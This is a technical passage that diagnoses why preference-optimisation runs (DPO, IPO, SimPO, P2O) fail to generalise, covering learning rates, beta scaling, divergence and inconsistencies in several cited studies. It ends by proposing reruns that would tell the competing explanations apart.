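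Gao and colleagues suggest that the hard pairs exceed what a model of a given size can learn. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the data, adding pairs from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest win rate with 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model with 81%. If the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, a larger model would be less likely to benefit from more of them, although it might also tolerate wrong labels better.

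The study measured win rates, so it doesn't show whether removing hard pairs from training improves accuracy on held-out pairs. Testing this requires an unfiltered held-out set. Removing the highest-loss pairs from that set too would raise the measured accuracy even if the model hadn't changed, because the model ranks most of those pairs wrongly.

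## Whether learning rate and training budget explain failures to converge

A model may rank new pairs at chance because training stopped too early or used the wrong learning rate, which is a simpler explanation than memorisation or bad labels. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, and the training budget is the number of updates. Developers often say that such a run "failed to converge", but the phrase can refer to several quantities, which settle at different times or not at all.

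### What can converge

The training loss usually appears to level off before the margin does. In the earlier simplified calculation of margin growth, a single pair's margin takes about 150 steps to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. The loss falls by less than 0.007 between those points, which is too small to see on a plot that starts at 0.69. The margin may never level off, because no finite margin minimises the DPO loss on separable data.

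Accuracy stops changing once margins stop crossing zero. In the same calculation, the model ranks the pair correctly from the first step, so accuracy on that pair converges long before its loss or margin does. Held-out accuracy can level off at 50% as easily as at 80%, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't show that training succeeded.

The quality of the model's own answers can peak before any of these quantities levels off. In Chen, Malladi and colleagues' experiment with Pythia-2.8B, for example, the win rate fell while the loss was still improving.

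A curve can also flatten simply because the learning rate is falling. Many runs reduce it linearly to zero, so the last tenth of the updates contributes about 1% of the sum of all the learning rates. Loss, margin and accuracy will look stable by the end, whether or not the model is near an optimum.

### What each fault predicts

We can test whether too little training or a wrong learning rate caused the failure, because each should produce a different pattern in the measurements. The table gives the expected patterns for DPO with an Adam-type optimiser. Before DPO training, the held-out loss is 0.69.

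| Fault | Training accuracy | Held-out loss | Average margin | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few or too small updates | Low and still rising | Just below 0.69 and still falling | Small | Small |
| Overfitting | Near 100% | Falls, then rises, sometimes above 0.69 | Large on training pairs, mixed in sign on held-out pairs | Moderate to large |
| Divergence (updates too large) | Erratic or falling | Jumps far above 0.69 | Large and erratic, possibly negative | Very large |
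| Beta too large | Can be high | Can exceed 0.69 after a small change in the model | Large | Small |
| Beta too small | Can be high | Close to 0.69 | Small | Large if training is long enough |

The last two rows describe problems with the margin's scale, which can make the margin look alarming or disappointing even when the ranking is fine. It therefore helps to divide the margin by beta before using the table.

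The 2023 log of *zephyr-7b-beta* mostly fits the overfitting row, although its held-out accuracy barely changed. Its held-out loss rose after reaching its lowest point, so too little training can't explain the rise.

### Why undertraining predicts small margins

Every DPO margin starts at zero, so an average margin of 5 at a beta of 0.1 means training has widened the average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses by 50 nats. A run that barely changed the model can't have done this. Too little training therefore doesn't by itself explain chance accuracy when margins are large, though it can when they are small.

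Three situations look like exceptions. The first is SimPO, whose margins don't start at zero. At a beta of 10, the worked pair has a SimPO margin of 5 before training. A developer can correct for this by subtracting the margin at step zero.

Long answers can also make the mean reward margin large after a brief run, because the gap can widen on a few long pairs while most pairs have hardly moved. The median margin would then still be close to zero.

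Finally, a short run can still change the model a lot if its learning rate is high. Twenty updates on 8 pairs each use only 160 pairs, which may be too few to learn a general preference from, but large updates could still produce wide margins on those pairs. Training longer on the same 160 pairs would probably not help, because the problem is too little data combined with updates that are too large.

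Ranking accuracy improved late in the Pythia-2.8B runs, so longer training may still sometimes raise accuracy, even though shorter training didn't cause the large margins.

### SimPO at its published learning rate

One recent SimPO failure looks like a clear case of undertraining. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open 7-billion-parameter model, training with each for one pass through about 209,000 pairs. For SimPO, they first used the learning rate from its official implementation, 1 × 10⁻⁶. The model "did not learn", so they doubled the rate. The second run averaged 40.6% across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, compared with 39.9% for the starting model and 41.0% for DPO.

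But SimPO has learned from less training elsewhere. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tuned it on Llama 3.1 8B, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* used it as a baseline on the instruction-tuned version of that model. Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in one update, so adding up the learning rates over a run gives a crude measure of how far the run could move the model. All these runs used batches of 128 pairs.

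| Study | Beta | Gamma | Peak rate | Updates | Sum of rates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 478 | 0.00014 | Win rate rose from 10.3% to 27.7% |
| *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* | 2.5 | 1.375 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 0.00014 | Beat DPO on 58.9% of 800 prompts |
| Dutulescu and colleagues, first run | 10 | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1,630 | 0.0008 | Did not learn |
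| Dutulescu and colleagues, second run | 10 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1,630 | 0.0016 | Benchmark average rose by 0.8 points |

The failed run's summed learning rate was nearly six times that of the two successful runs. A rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ is therefore not too small for SimPO in general, so something about this combination of model, data, beta and software must have made it too small here.

Rounding is one possible cause. Dutulescu and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, its values are about 0.00012 apart. If the software stored the weights only in this format, adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 would not change it. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, only weights smaller than about 0.0005 could change, and doubling the rate would raise that limit to about 0.001. Many training programs avoid the problem by keeping a 32-bit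 copy of the weights, so this is only a guess.

If the failed run was merely too short, 3,260 updates at the original rate should have worked about as well as 1,630 at twice the rate, but no number of extra updates would have helped if rounding erased them. Dutulescu and colleagues don't report the run's margin or accuracy, so we can't tell which row of the table of faults it belongs in, or use it as evidence that undertraining produces large margins.

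### Tuning the rate and beta together

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether settings explain why one method does worse than another. They compared eight methods, training for one pass through the data and trying at least six betas per method and, in most cases, three or four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives the settings that produced the best answers with DPO and IPO. "Chat" means training on UltraFeedback.

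| Model and task | DPO rate | DPO beta | IPO rate | IPO beta | IPO target gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 10 |
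| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 100 |

DPO's usual beta of 0.1 was best in only one of the six settings. On chat data with Llama 3.1 8B, the best value was more than thirty times smaller.

Beta can matter more than the choice of method. Two of the eight methods, ORPO and ASFT, score an answer by its odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the model's length-adjusted probability for the answer. Neither originally had a beta, which is equivalent to a beta of 1. On the summarisation task, Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta and tuned it, keeping the learning rate that had worked best without it. ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. The scale of ASFT's scores was the main problem, but a developer who had tested only the original version might have blamed the method or tried training for longer.

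Tuning removed most of the differences between methods that compare the two answers directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best length-controlled win rates of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO were between 26.8% and 28.3%, with standard errors of about 0.8 points. Some of those results depended on finding exactly the right setting. ORPO had the highest win rate of the four, but its three best settings averaged 25.7%, slightly below the 26.2% average for DPO's three best.

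The other four methods, which score the chosen and rejected answers separately, reached win rates of only 20.8% to 23.2%. Every method had its own sweep, which is evidence against the learning rate or beta causing these lower win rates. The evidence is weaker because the best learning rates were often at the edge of the range tested. Three of these four methods did best at the lowest learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁷, so an even lower one might have suited them better. DPO did best at the highest or lowest learning rate in four of the six settings.

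Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that the remaining difference comes from limited capacity. A loss that scores answers separately also pushes the model to change the average score of each prompt's answers, which doesn't affect their ranking and may use capacity that harder pairs need. In a toy experiment, they trained networks with one to eight hidden units on 2,000 invented examples, using 1,000 random seeds for each setting. With more than four units, the two kinds of loss ranked pairs about equally well. If the explanation is right, a small model can converge fully and still rank badly, whatever the learning rate.

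### IPO's target gap and its units

The same beta value in the IPO column can mean very different things in different software. Gorbatovski and colleagues write IPO's τ as beta and sum the log-probabilities over each answer, so the target gap is 1/(2 × beta) nats for the whole answer. Their best values on Llama and Mistral, 0.001 to 0.005, give targets of 500 to 100 nats. The common value of 0.1 gives a target of 5 nats, 20 to 100 times smaller.

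In software that averages log-probabilities, the target is a gap per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a total gap of 500 nats is 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a beta of 0.2. Copying a beta of 0.001 into that software would set the target at 500 nats per token, which no run is likely to approach.

A wide target also changes how IPO trains. With a target of 500 nats, the push is 1,100 on a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 50 nats and 900 on a pair that it ranks correctly by 50 nats, so the loss widens all gaps at nearly the same rate. With a target of 5 nats, the pushes are 110 and −90, so training narrows the second gap while correcting the first.

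The best target was 500 nats, but the gaps may not have reached it. Gorbatovski and colleagues report drift and answer quality but not gaps, and their one-pass runs may have stopped well short. If so, IPO produced its best answers without converging to its own optimum. Tuned IPO reached 28.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, against 26.8% for DPO, whereas in Meng and colleagues' earlier comparison IPO trailed DPO on all four models. The two studies used different models and settings, but a badly chosen target could account for part of the earlier deficit.

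Dutulescu and colleagues set IPO's τ to 0.1 to match DPO's beta, because the original IPO paper has no recipe for language models. IPO averaged 40.7% and DPO averaged 41.0%. This comparison is a weak test of IPO, because setting τ equal to beta doesn't ensure that the two methods are equally constrained.

### How a small beta can look like a bad learning rate

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted answer quality against the learning rate divided by beta. For each method, the curves for the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models had similar shapes, with small horizontal shifts. The ratio is a reasonable guide to how far a model can drift during training, since a higher learning rate or a lower beta allows more drift. But developers can't copy one value across models, because the ratio for DPO's best setting ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁶ on Qwen2.5 7B to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ on Llama 3.1 8B.

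Two runs with the same ratio of learning rate to beta can be at very different stages of training. Suppose that each update at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ widens a gap by 0.5 nats, and that growth stops when the margin reaches 5. With a beta of 0.1, the run converges after 100 updates, when the gap is 50 nats. Dividing both the learning rate and beta by ten keeps the ratio at 1 × 10⁻⁵, but each update then widens the gap by only 0.05 nats, and growth doesn't stop until the gap reaches 500 nats. After 400 updates, this second run has a gap of only 20 nats and a margin of 0.2.

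A very small beta can work best in one study and fail in another. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results on Llama 3.1 8B with a beta of 0.003. Dutulescu and colleagues swept beta at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and found that DPO did best at about 0.02, fell sharply below that and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. The learning rates in their runs, summed over training steps, came to about 34 times the total for the Llama run. This gave the model much more room to move away from its starting point, so beta's restraint on that movement probably mattered far more.

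The high learning rate does not seem to explain the failure by itself. In a control experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues kept the rate, the number of updates and the beta of 0.002, but multiplied every rejected token's contribution by 0.489. The model averaged 45.7% across benchmarks, well above the 41.0% of DPO at its ordinary settings. Large updates therefore did harm mainly when combined with the full penalty on rejected answers, as one might expect if that penalty was also suppressing text the model needed. Their own method, GAW-PO, which gives smaller weights to rejected tokens whose gradients resemble those of good answers, scored 47.8% in the same conditions.

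The learning rate may also explain part of that paper's main result. GAW-PO averaged 42.0% to DPO's 41.0% at a beta of 0.1, but GAW-PO trained at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and DPO at 2 × 10⁻⁶. When Dutulescu and colleagues ran both at the higher rate, the two methods behaved similarly at larger betas. GAW-PO's advantage at very small betas doesn't come from a difference in learning rates.

### A failure at the same rate and budget as DPO

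In the main experiments of *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, most methods used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and all made 150 updates. Those updates covered 19,200 of the 36,299 pairs, about half of one pass, so the models could not memorise pairs through repetition. The β-DPO baseline still failed badly. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat DPO on only 8.7% of 800 prompts and wrote answers more than twice as long.

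A difference in rate or budget can't explain why DPO succeeded and β-DPO didn't, although a lower rate might have rescued β-DPO. Its beta is a more likely suspect. The implementation recalculates beta for every batch as

beta = 0.05 × ( 1 + 0.2 × (batch average gap − running average gap) )

with a floor of 0.001. A batch whose average gap is 4.9 nats below the running average is enough to reach the floor. In Chen and colleagues' translation study, individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 120 nats at a beta of 0.1, so an average over 100 such pairs would often swing by 10 nats or more. If the gaps here varied as much, beta would have jumped repeatedly between its floor and several times its normal value. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

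The same study searched only a narrow range of learning rates. For its own methods, it tried 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ and chose the lowest. It tried two rates each for SimPO and SPO-basic, another method without a reference model, and chose the lower for SimPO and the higher for SPO-basic. Each choice was at the edge of its range, so the best rate could lie outside it. The study didn't vary DPO's rate. It made every choice using a reward model's scores for generated answers, and the rate that scores best may not give the highest accuracy on held-out pairs.

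### Runs that would separate the explanations

A developer with large margins and poor held-out accuracy should first score a fixed sample of training pairs with the finished model, since batch accuracies logged during the run come from many different versions of it. If training accuracy is near 100% and held-out accuracy is near 50%, the model has fitted its data and undertraining is ruled out. If both are near 50% despite wide gaps in nats, divergence or a few extreme pairs become more likely. Further runs can then test the remaining explanations:

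| Extra run | Result that supports undertraining | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the learning rate | Margin and both accuracies rise | Margin rises but held-out accuracy doesn't |
| A third of the learning rate | Margin and both accuracies fall | Margin falls but held-out accuracy rises |
| Twice as many updates | Held-out loss keeps falling and accuracy rises | Held-out loss rises and accuracy stays flat |
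| Ten times the beta, same rate | Gap in nats hardly changes | Gap in nats shrinks sharply |

The beta test assumes an Adam-type optimiser and margins that are still small. The learning-rate sweep should extend until performance gets worse at both the low and high ends, which few of the searches above did.

The SimPO case suggests that a higher rate and a longer run aren't interchangeable, so a developer needs both. If the rate falls linearly to zero, a checkpoint halfway through a long run isn't equivalent to the end of a short one, because its learning rate is still high. The longer run should therefore start from the beginning with its own schedule. With a constant rate, as in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* after its first 20 updates, one long run can replace several shorter ones.

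Each setting also needs several seeds. Four rates with three seeds each make 12 runs, and at the three to six hours on eight GPUs that Gorbatovski and colleagues needed per run, the sweep would take 12 to 24 GPU-days. The extra runs are worthwhile because the spread of results across seeds, which an average hides, helps identify the fault. Held-out accuracies of 50%, 51% and 52% suggest that the data or the settings consistently prevent learning, whereas 50%, 51% and 70% suggest unstable training that sometimes succeeds. In the second case, a lower learning rate is the first thing to try.

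## One experiment with a large margin and chance accuracy

In one run that Liu and colleagues report, the average reward margin was about 3.7 while accuracy on held-out pairs was about 48%. These figures are almost the same as those for the hundred invented pairs with margins of +10 and −2.

In this run, Liu and colleagues tested their own method, proximal preference optimisation (P2O), with one part switched off, so the loss wasn't DPO. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) describes a different method with a similar name. That method addresses the tendency of DPO and related losses to make both answers less likely.

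### How the P2O loss works

P2O borrows an idea from PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues compared with DPO. Before each batch, the trainer saves a snapshot of the model, π_old. Write h(y) for the implicit reward β × s(y), and ρ(y) for the ratio π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), which is 1 when the trainer takes the snapshot. The loss computes two margins:

unclipped: ρ(y_c) × h(y_c) − ρ(y_r) × h(y_r)

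clipped: the same, with each ρ limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε

It puts the smaller of the two into −log σ and adds the penalty λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref). In the main experiments ε was 0.15, which kept the clipped ratios between 0.85 and 1.15. The trainer made three updates on each batch before taking a new snapshot.

Liu and colleagues intend the clipping to limit how far the model moves within a batch and the KL penalty to limit how far it moves over the whole run. They argue that DPO has no within-batch limit, so with repeated training on a fixed dataset the model drifts further and generalises worse.

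The paper also proposes a second method, PKTO, which replaces the implicit rewards with KTO's distances from a baseline. The printed formula for PKTO has a sign error. With the baseline at zero and equal weights, it should reduce to P2O, but it adds the rejected answer's reward instead of subtracting it. If the sign is corrected, the baseline cancels whenever the two ratios are equal and the two weights are equal, so it isn't obvious what the baseline contributes.

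### The setup and the results for GPT-2

Liu and colleagues trained three models: the smallest GPT-2, the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They drew 400 training pairs and 100 held-out pairs from each of Anthropic's dialogue data, UltraFeedback and Orca. Every method used AdamW, batches of 8 pairs, two passes through the data, a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a beta of 0.2.

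The table gives the results for the small GPT-2 on Anthropic's data. Accuracy here means reward accuracy, as in TRL. Dividing each margin by 0.2 gives the gap in nats.

| Method | Accuracy | Average margin | Gap (nats) | Drift (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2O without clipping | about 48% | about 3.7 | 18.5 | about 60.9 |
| P2O | 54.7% | 0.459 | 2.3 | 0.871 |
| PKTO | 59.3% | 0.343 | 1.7 | 0.409 |
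| DPO | 56.0% | 0.329 | 1.6 | 1.125 |
| KTO | 52.7% | 0.396 | 2.0 | 2.764 |
| IPO | 48.7% | −0.071 | −0.4 | 0.865 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that clipping is the essential stabiliser and that the KL penalty alone can't prevent reward hacking (scoring well on a training objective in a way that defeats its purpose). In their ablation, removing the KL penalty but keeping the clipping gave an accuracy of about 59% and a drift of 0.92, against 56% and 0.79 for the full method. Clipping clearly made a large difference to this loss, but that doesn't establish whether the unclipped result applies to DPO.

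### Why the unclipped run looks like divergence

The unclipped run ended with a worse value of its objective than it started with, whereas a model that had hacked the objective would have improved it. An untrained model has a preference loss of 0.69 and a KL penalty of zero. Liu and colleagues set λ between 0.08 and 0.1, so the measured KL drift of 60.9 adds at least 4.9 to the loss. Since the preference loss can't be negative, the total was at least seven times its starting value, unless the KL in the loss differs greatly from the one they measured.

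The drift also implies that the model no longer wrote anything like ordinary text. A drift of 60.9 nats per token means the model was favouring tokens that the reference model would typically give a probability below 10⁻²⁶.

These figures match the divergence row in the previous section's table of faults. Undertraining can't explain a model that moved this far. Beta can't explain the margin either, because every method used a beta of 0.2 and the margin was still eight times P2O's.

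The average margin of 3.7 may not be reliably above zero. Liu and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of the margins, but with an accuracy of 48% it must be at least 3.9, by Cantelli's inequality. In a model that has drifted this far, it could easily be ten times larger. A standard deviation of 37 would give a standard error of 3.7 over 100 pairs, as large as the average itself.

### How the ratio changes the gradient

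The unclipped P2O loss differs from DPO. The appendix contains an attempt to recover DPO from P2O by removing the clipping and the KL penalty and setting the snapshot equal to the reference model. The resulting formula "is not DPO", because the ratios still multiply the rewards. The two losses agree only while the ratios stay close to 1.

Even then, their gradients differ. The unclipped margin changes with each answer's log-probability at these rates:

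chosen answer: β × ρ(y_c) × (1 + s(y_c))

rejected answer: −β × ρ(y_r) × (1 + s(y_r))

In DPO the rates are β and −β. Liu and colleagues describe the extra factor, 1 + s(y), as typically close to 1 near convergence, when the model is close to the reference. The factor is close to 1 only if the log-ratio of the whole answer is well below 1 nat in size, and the log-ratios in the worked pair, +2 and −6, are too large for that.

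For that pair, the factors are 3 and −5. With a beta of 0.2 and both ratios at 1, P2O pushes the chosen answer up at a rate of 0.6 and the rejected answer up at a rate of 1.0, whereas DPO would push the rejected answer down at a rate of 0.2. The direction of P2O's push reverses for any answer whose log-probability has fallen more than 1 nat relative to the reference model. If the chosen answer has fallen that far, as often happens under likelihood displacement, P2O pushes it down further.

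When clipping takes effect, the ratio becomes a constant, which removes the factor. A clipped answer in P2O still has a gradient, between 0.85 and 1.15 times its gradient in DPO, because the implicit reward depends on the model. Clipping may therefore have helped mainly by making the loss more like DPO's. Liu and colleagues write that a clipped pair contributes no gradient, which is true in PPO, where the ratio multiplies a fixed score, but not in P2O.

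One result counts against this account. On the first update after each snapshot, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. A version of P2O with one update per batch is therefore exposed to the extra factor throughout, but Liu and colleagues report no explosion for it. The extra factor may not be the cause. That version also made only a third as many updates, which may have been too few for it to diverge.

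The software might also differ from the paper's formula. *P²O* (starkjiang), the method's public code repository, describes a loss in which a single ratio multiplies the whole margin and depends on the average change per token, not the total change. For a 50-token answer, a ratio of 1.15 corresponds to a total change of 0.14 nats in the paper's version and 7 nats in the repository's, so under the repository's definition the model would have to change fifty times as much before clipping began.

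### What the sweeps add

Liu and colleagues varied four settings of P2O, again with the small GPT-2 on Anthropic's data.

| Setting | Range | Margin | Drift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.05 to 0.5 | Rose from 0.2 to 1.6 | Rose from 0.8 to 1.2 | 54% to 56% |
| KL penalty weight λ | 0 to 0.1 | Not given | Fell from about 1.0 to 0.3 | About 54% |
| Clipping range ε | 0.05 to 0.30 | Rose | Rose | Highest near 0.15 |
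| Updates per batch | 1, 3 and 5 | Exploded at 5 | Above 60 at 5 | 51%, 56%, then collapsed |

In the beta sweep, the margin grew because its units changed. Dividing the margin by beta gives a gap of 4 nats at a beta of 0.05 and 3.2 nats at 0.5, so the gap narrowed slightly while the margin rose eightfold. Liu and colleagues interpret the result similarly, calling beta a scaling factor for the reward.

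Drift rose with beta, whereas in an ideally trained DPO model it would fall. A likely reason is that beta multiplies the gradient of the preference loss but not that of the KL penalty, so raising beta weakens the penalty relative to the preference loss. AdamW wouldn't cancel this effect, because it rescales the sum of the two gradients.

A stronger KL penalty cut drift by about 70% but did not change accuracy. Within this range, drift wasn't keeping accuracy low, which is some evidence against the argument that DPO generalises badly because it drifts. Drift may still matter when it is fifty times larger.

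The run with five updates per batch collapsed even with clipping on, and it drifted by more than 60, about as much as the unclipped run. So clipping isn't enough to keep training stable. The paper proves a bound on the KL divergence from the snapshot, but the proof assumes that the ratios stay within the clipping range. Clipping a ratio in the loss doesn't stop the model from moving outside that range.

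Liu and colleagues calculate an optimum of about 6.7 updates per batch. They acknowledge that this does not match practice, and they reinterpret it as an upper limit after training failed at five updates. They suggest that too many updates push the ratios out of range, and that clipping then masks the gradient. However, masking should slow a run down, not make it explode as this one did.

Overly large updates would explain both failures more simply. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 1 × 10⁻⁵ for training adapters with DPO, and describes this as higher than the usual rate for full fine-tuning. This experiment used twice that rate, and the paper doesn't mention adapters. A model as small as GPT-2 can often tolerate a higher rate, so a run at a lower rate is needed to test this explanation.

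### DPO had fewer updates than P2O

Two passes over 400 pairs in batches of 8 make 100 batches. If the baselines made one update per batch, as is normal, DPO made 100 updates and P2O made 300. P2O also used each pair six times, while DPO used each pair twice. Any advantage P2O had over DPO may come from the additional training.

The version with one update per batch allows a fairer comparison. Its accuracy was 51% and DPO's was 56%, a difference within sampling error. DPO also ran without a KL penalty, so P2O's lower drift isn't due to clipping alone.

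DPO's own accuracy of 56.0% is hard to interpret. Training changed the model substantially, since its drift of 1.125 nats per token exceeds the highest figure in Kruzhilov's runs, 0.83, although the models and perhaps the measurements differ. But the average gap was only 1.6 nats, so most of that drift did not separate the two answers in a typical pair. The model could have memorised the 400 training pairs or failed to fit even those. Training accuracy would distinguish these two cases, but Liu and colleagues don't report it.

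### What the IPO baseline used and why it did worst

The paper wrongly cites Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) for IPO instead of Azar and colleagues. In the cited paper, *IPO*, the letters stand for implicit preference optimisation, in which a language model scores its own answers by the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" when asked whether an answer is suitable. The method then uses these scores to build preference pairs for ordinary DPO.

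Even so, Liu and colleagues probably used the squared loss. They list a τ of 0.1, which the squared loss requires but Garg and colleagues' method doesn't. starkjiang's repository also attributes IPO to Azar and describes its loss as squared. The repository differs from the paper in other ways, so this isn't conclusive.

If the loss was squared, the target gap was 5 nats, which is a margin of 1.0 at the other methods' beta of 0.2. The average held-out margin of −0.071 is far below that.

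Undertraining would explain the small margin but not the drift of 0.865, about three quarters of DPO's. A target on the wrong scale is a better explanation. If the software averages log-probabilities, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes for this loss, a target of 5 nats per token is probably out of reach. If it sums them, 5 nats is a small target for a model that has moved nearly 1 nat per token. It is also a hundredth of the target Gorbatovski and colleagues used to get their best chat results.

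It is also possible that IPO reached its target on the training pairs but failed to generalise. The figures for held-out pairs can't rule this out.

It is also uncertain whether IPO did worse than DPO, because the 7.3-point difference in accuracy is within sampling error. Liu and colleagues take IPO's negative margin as a sign of unstable preference separation, but an average of −0.071 over 100 pairs is within one standard error of zero if the margins have a standard deviation above 0.71.

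### Conflicts within the paper

Liu and colleagues report two sets of accuracies for the same model and dataset:

| Method | Main comparison | Stability comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 56.0% |
| IPO | 48% | 48.7% |
| KTO | 59% | 52.7% |
| P2O | 62% | 54.7% |
| PKTO | 63% | 59.3% |

P2O scores 4 points higher than DPO in the main comparison and 1.3 points lower in the other. The accuracies in the right-hand column can't be counts out of 100, because four of the five aren't whole percentages. All five match counts out of 150, from 73 correct for IPO to 89 for PKTO. They could also be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

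The ablations add to the uncertainty. P2O without a KL penalty has an accuracy of about 59% in one ablation and 54% in another. P2O's drift is 0.3 in the sweep with λ at 0.1, but 0.871 in the stability comparison, where λ is between 0.08 and 0.1.

The paper claims that P2O and PKTO were the top two methods in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But in the paper's main comparison, P2O came fourth on Orca with both the medium GPT-2 (63%, against 77% for DPO) and Llama 3.2 (73%, against 80%). It also tied with DPO for second place on UltraFeedback with the medium GPT-2.

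Some of the UltraFeedback accuracies are too low to be chance. With Llama 3.2, KTO scored 34% and IPO 35%, about three standard errors below 50%, so something made these models favour the rejected answers. The length bias of summed log-ratios could be responsible, and truncation could also matter. The paper's text gives a limit of 256 tokens for the prompt and answer together, while its hyperparameter list gives 128. Under either limit, the model would compare only the openings of long answers.

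The training data may not match the described setup, either. Liu and colleagues report 4 to 8 hours per run and a total of about 100 GPU-hours. Forty-five separate runs, one for each combination of method, model and dataset, would have taken at least 180 hours. Fifteen runs that each covered all three datasets would fit the total much better, and starkjiang's code trains on three datasets in sequence within each pass. If the runs were combined this way, the GPT-2 in the table had also trained on other data after its last batch of Anthropic's dialogues, and every method had made three times as many updates as in a separate run.

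### Reruns that would decide

| Rerun | Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped P2O at a tenth of the learning rate | Drift stays near 1 nat per token | The updates were too large |
| Unclipped P2O, treating the ratios as constants when computing the gradient | Drift stays near 1 nat per token | The extra factor caused the divergence |
| DPO with three updates per batch | Accuracy matches P2O's and drift stays moderate | P2O gained from extra training, not from clipping |
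| DPO with three updates per batch | Drift explodes | Clipping protects against repeated updates |
| IPO with τ at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 | Accuracy rises clearly at one of the smaller values | The original target was on the wrong scale |
| DPO and IPO as before, scored on the training pairs | Accuracy near 100% | The models memorised their pairs |

Each rerun needs far more than 100 held-out pairs. Anthropic's dataset is large enough for a developer to set aside 2,500, which would reduce the standard error of an accuracy near 50% to 1 percentage point. Saving the margin for each pair would show whether the average of 3.7 came from a few extreme pairs.

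The reruns would not take long. starkjiang estimates that training the small GPT-2 with all five methods takes about 140 minutes on a single T4, a modest data-centre GPU. That averages 28 minutes per method, so five seeds of one setting would also take about 140 minutes, plus the time to score the larger held-out set.
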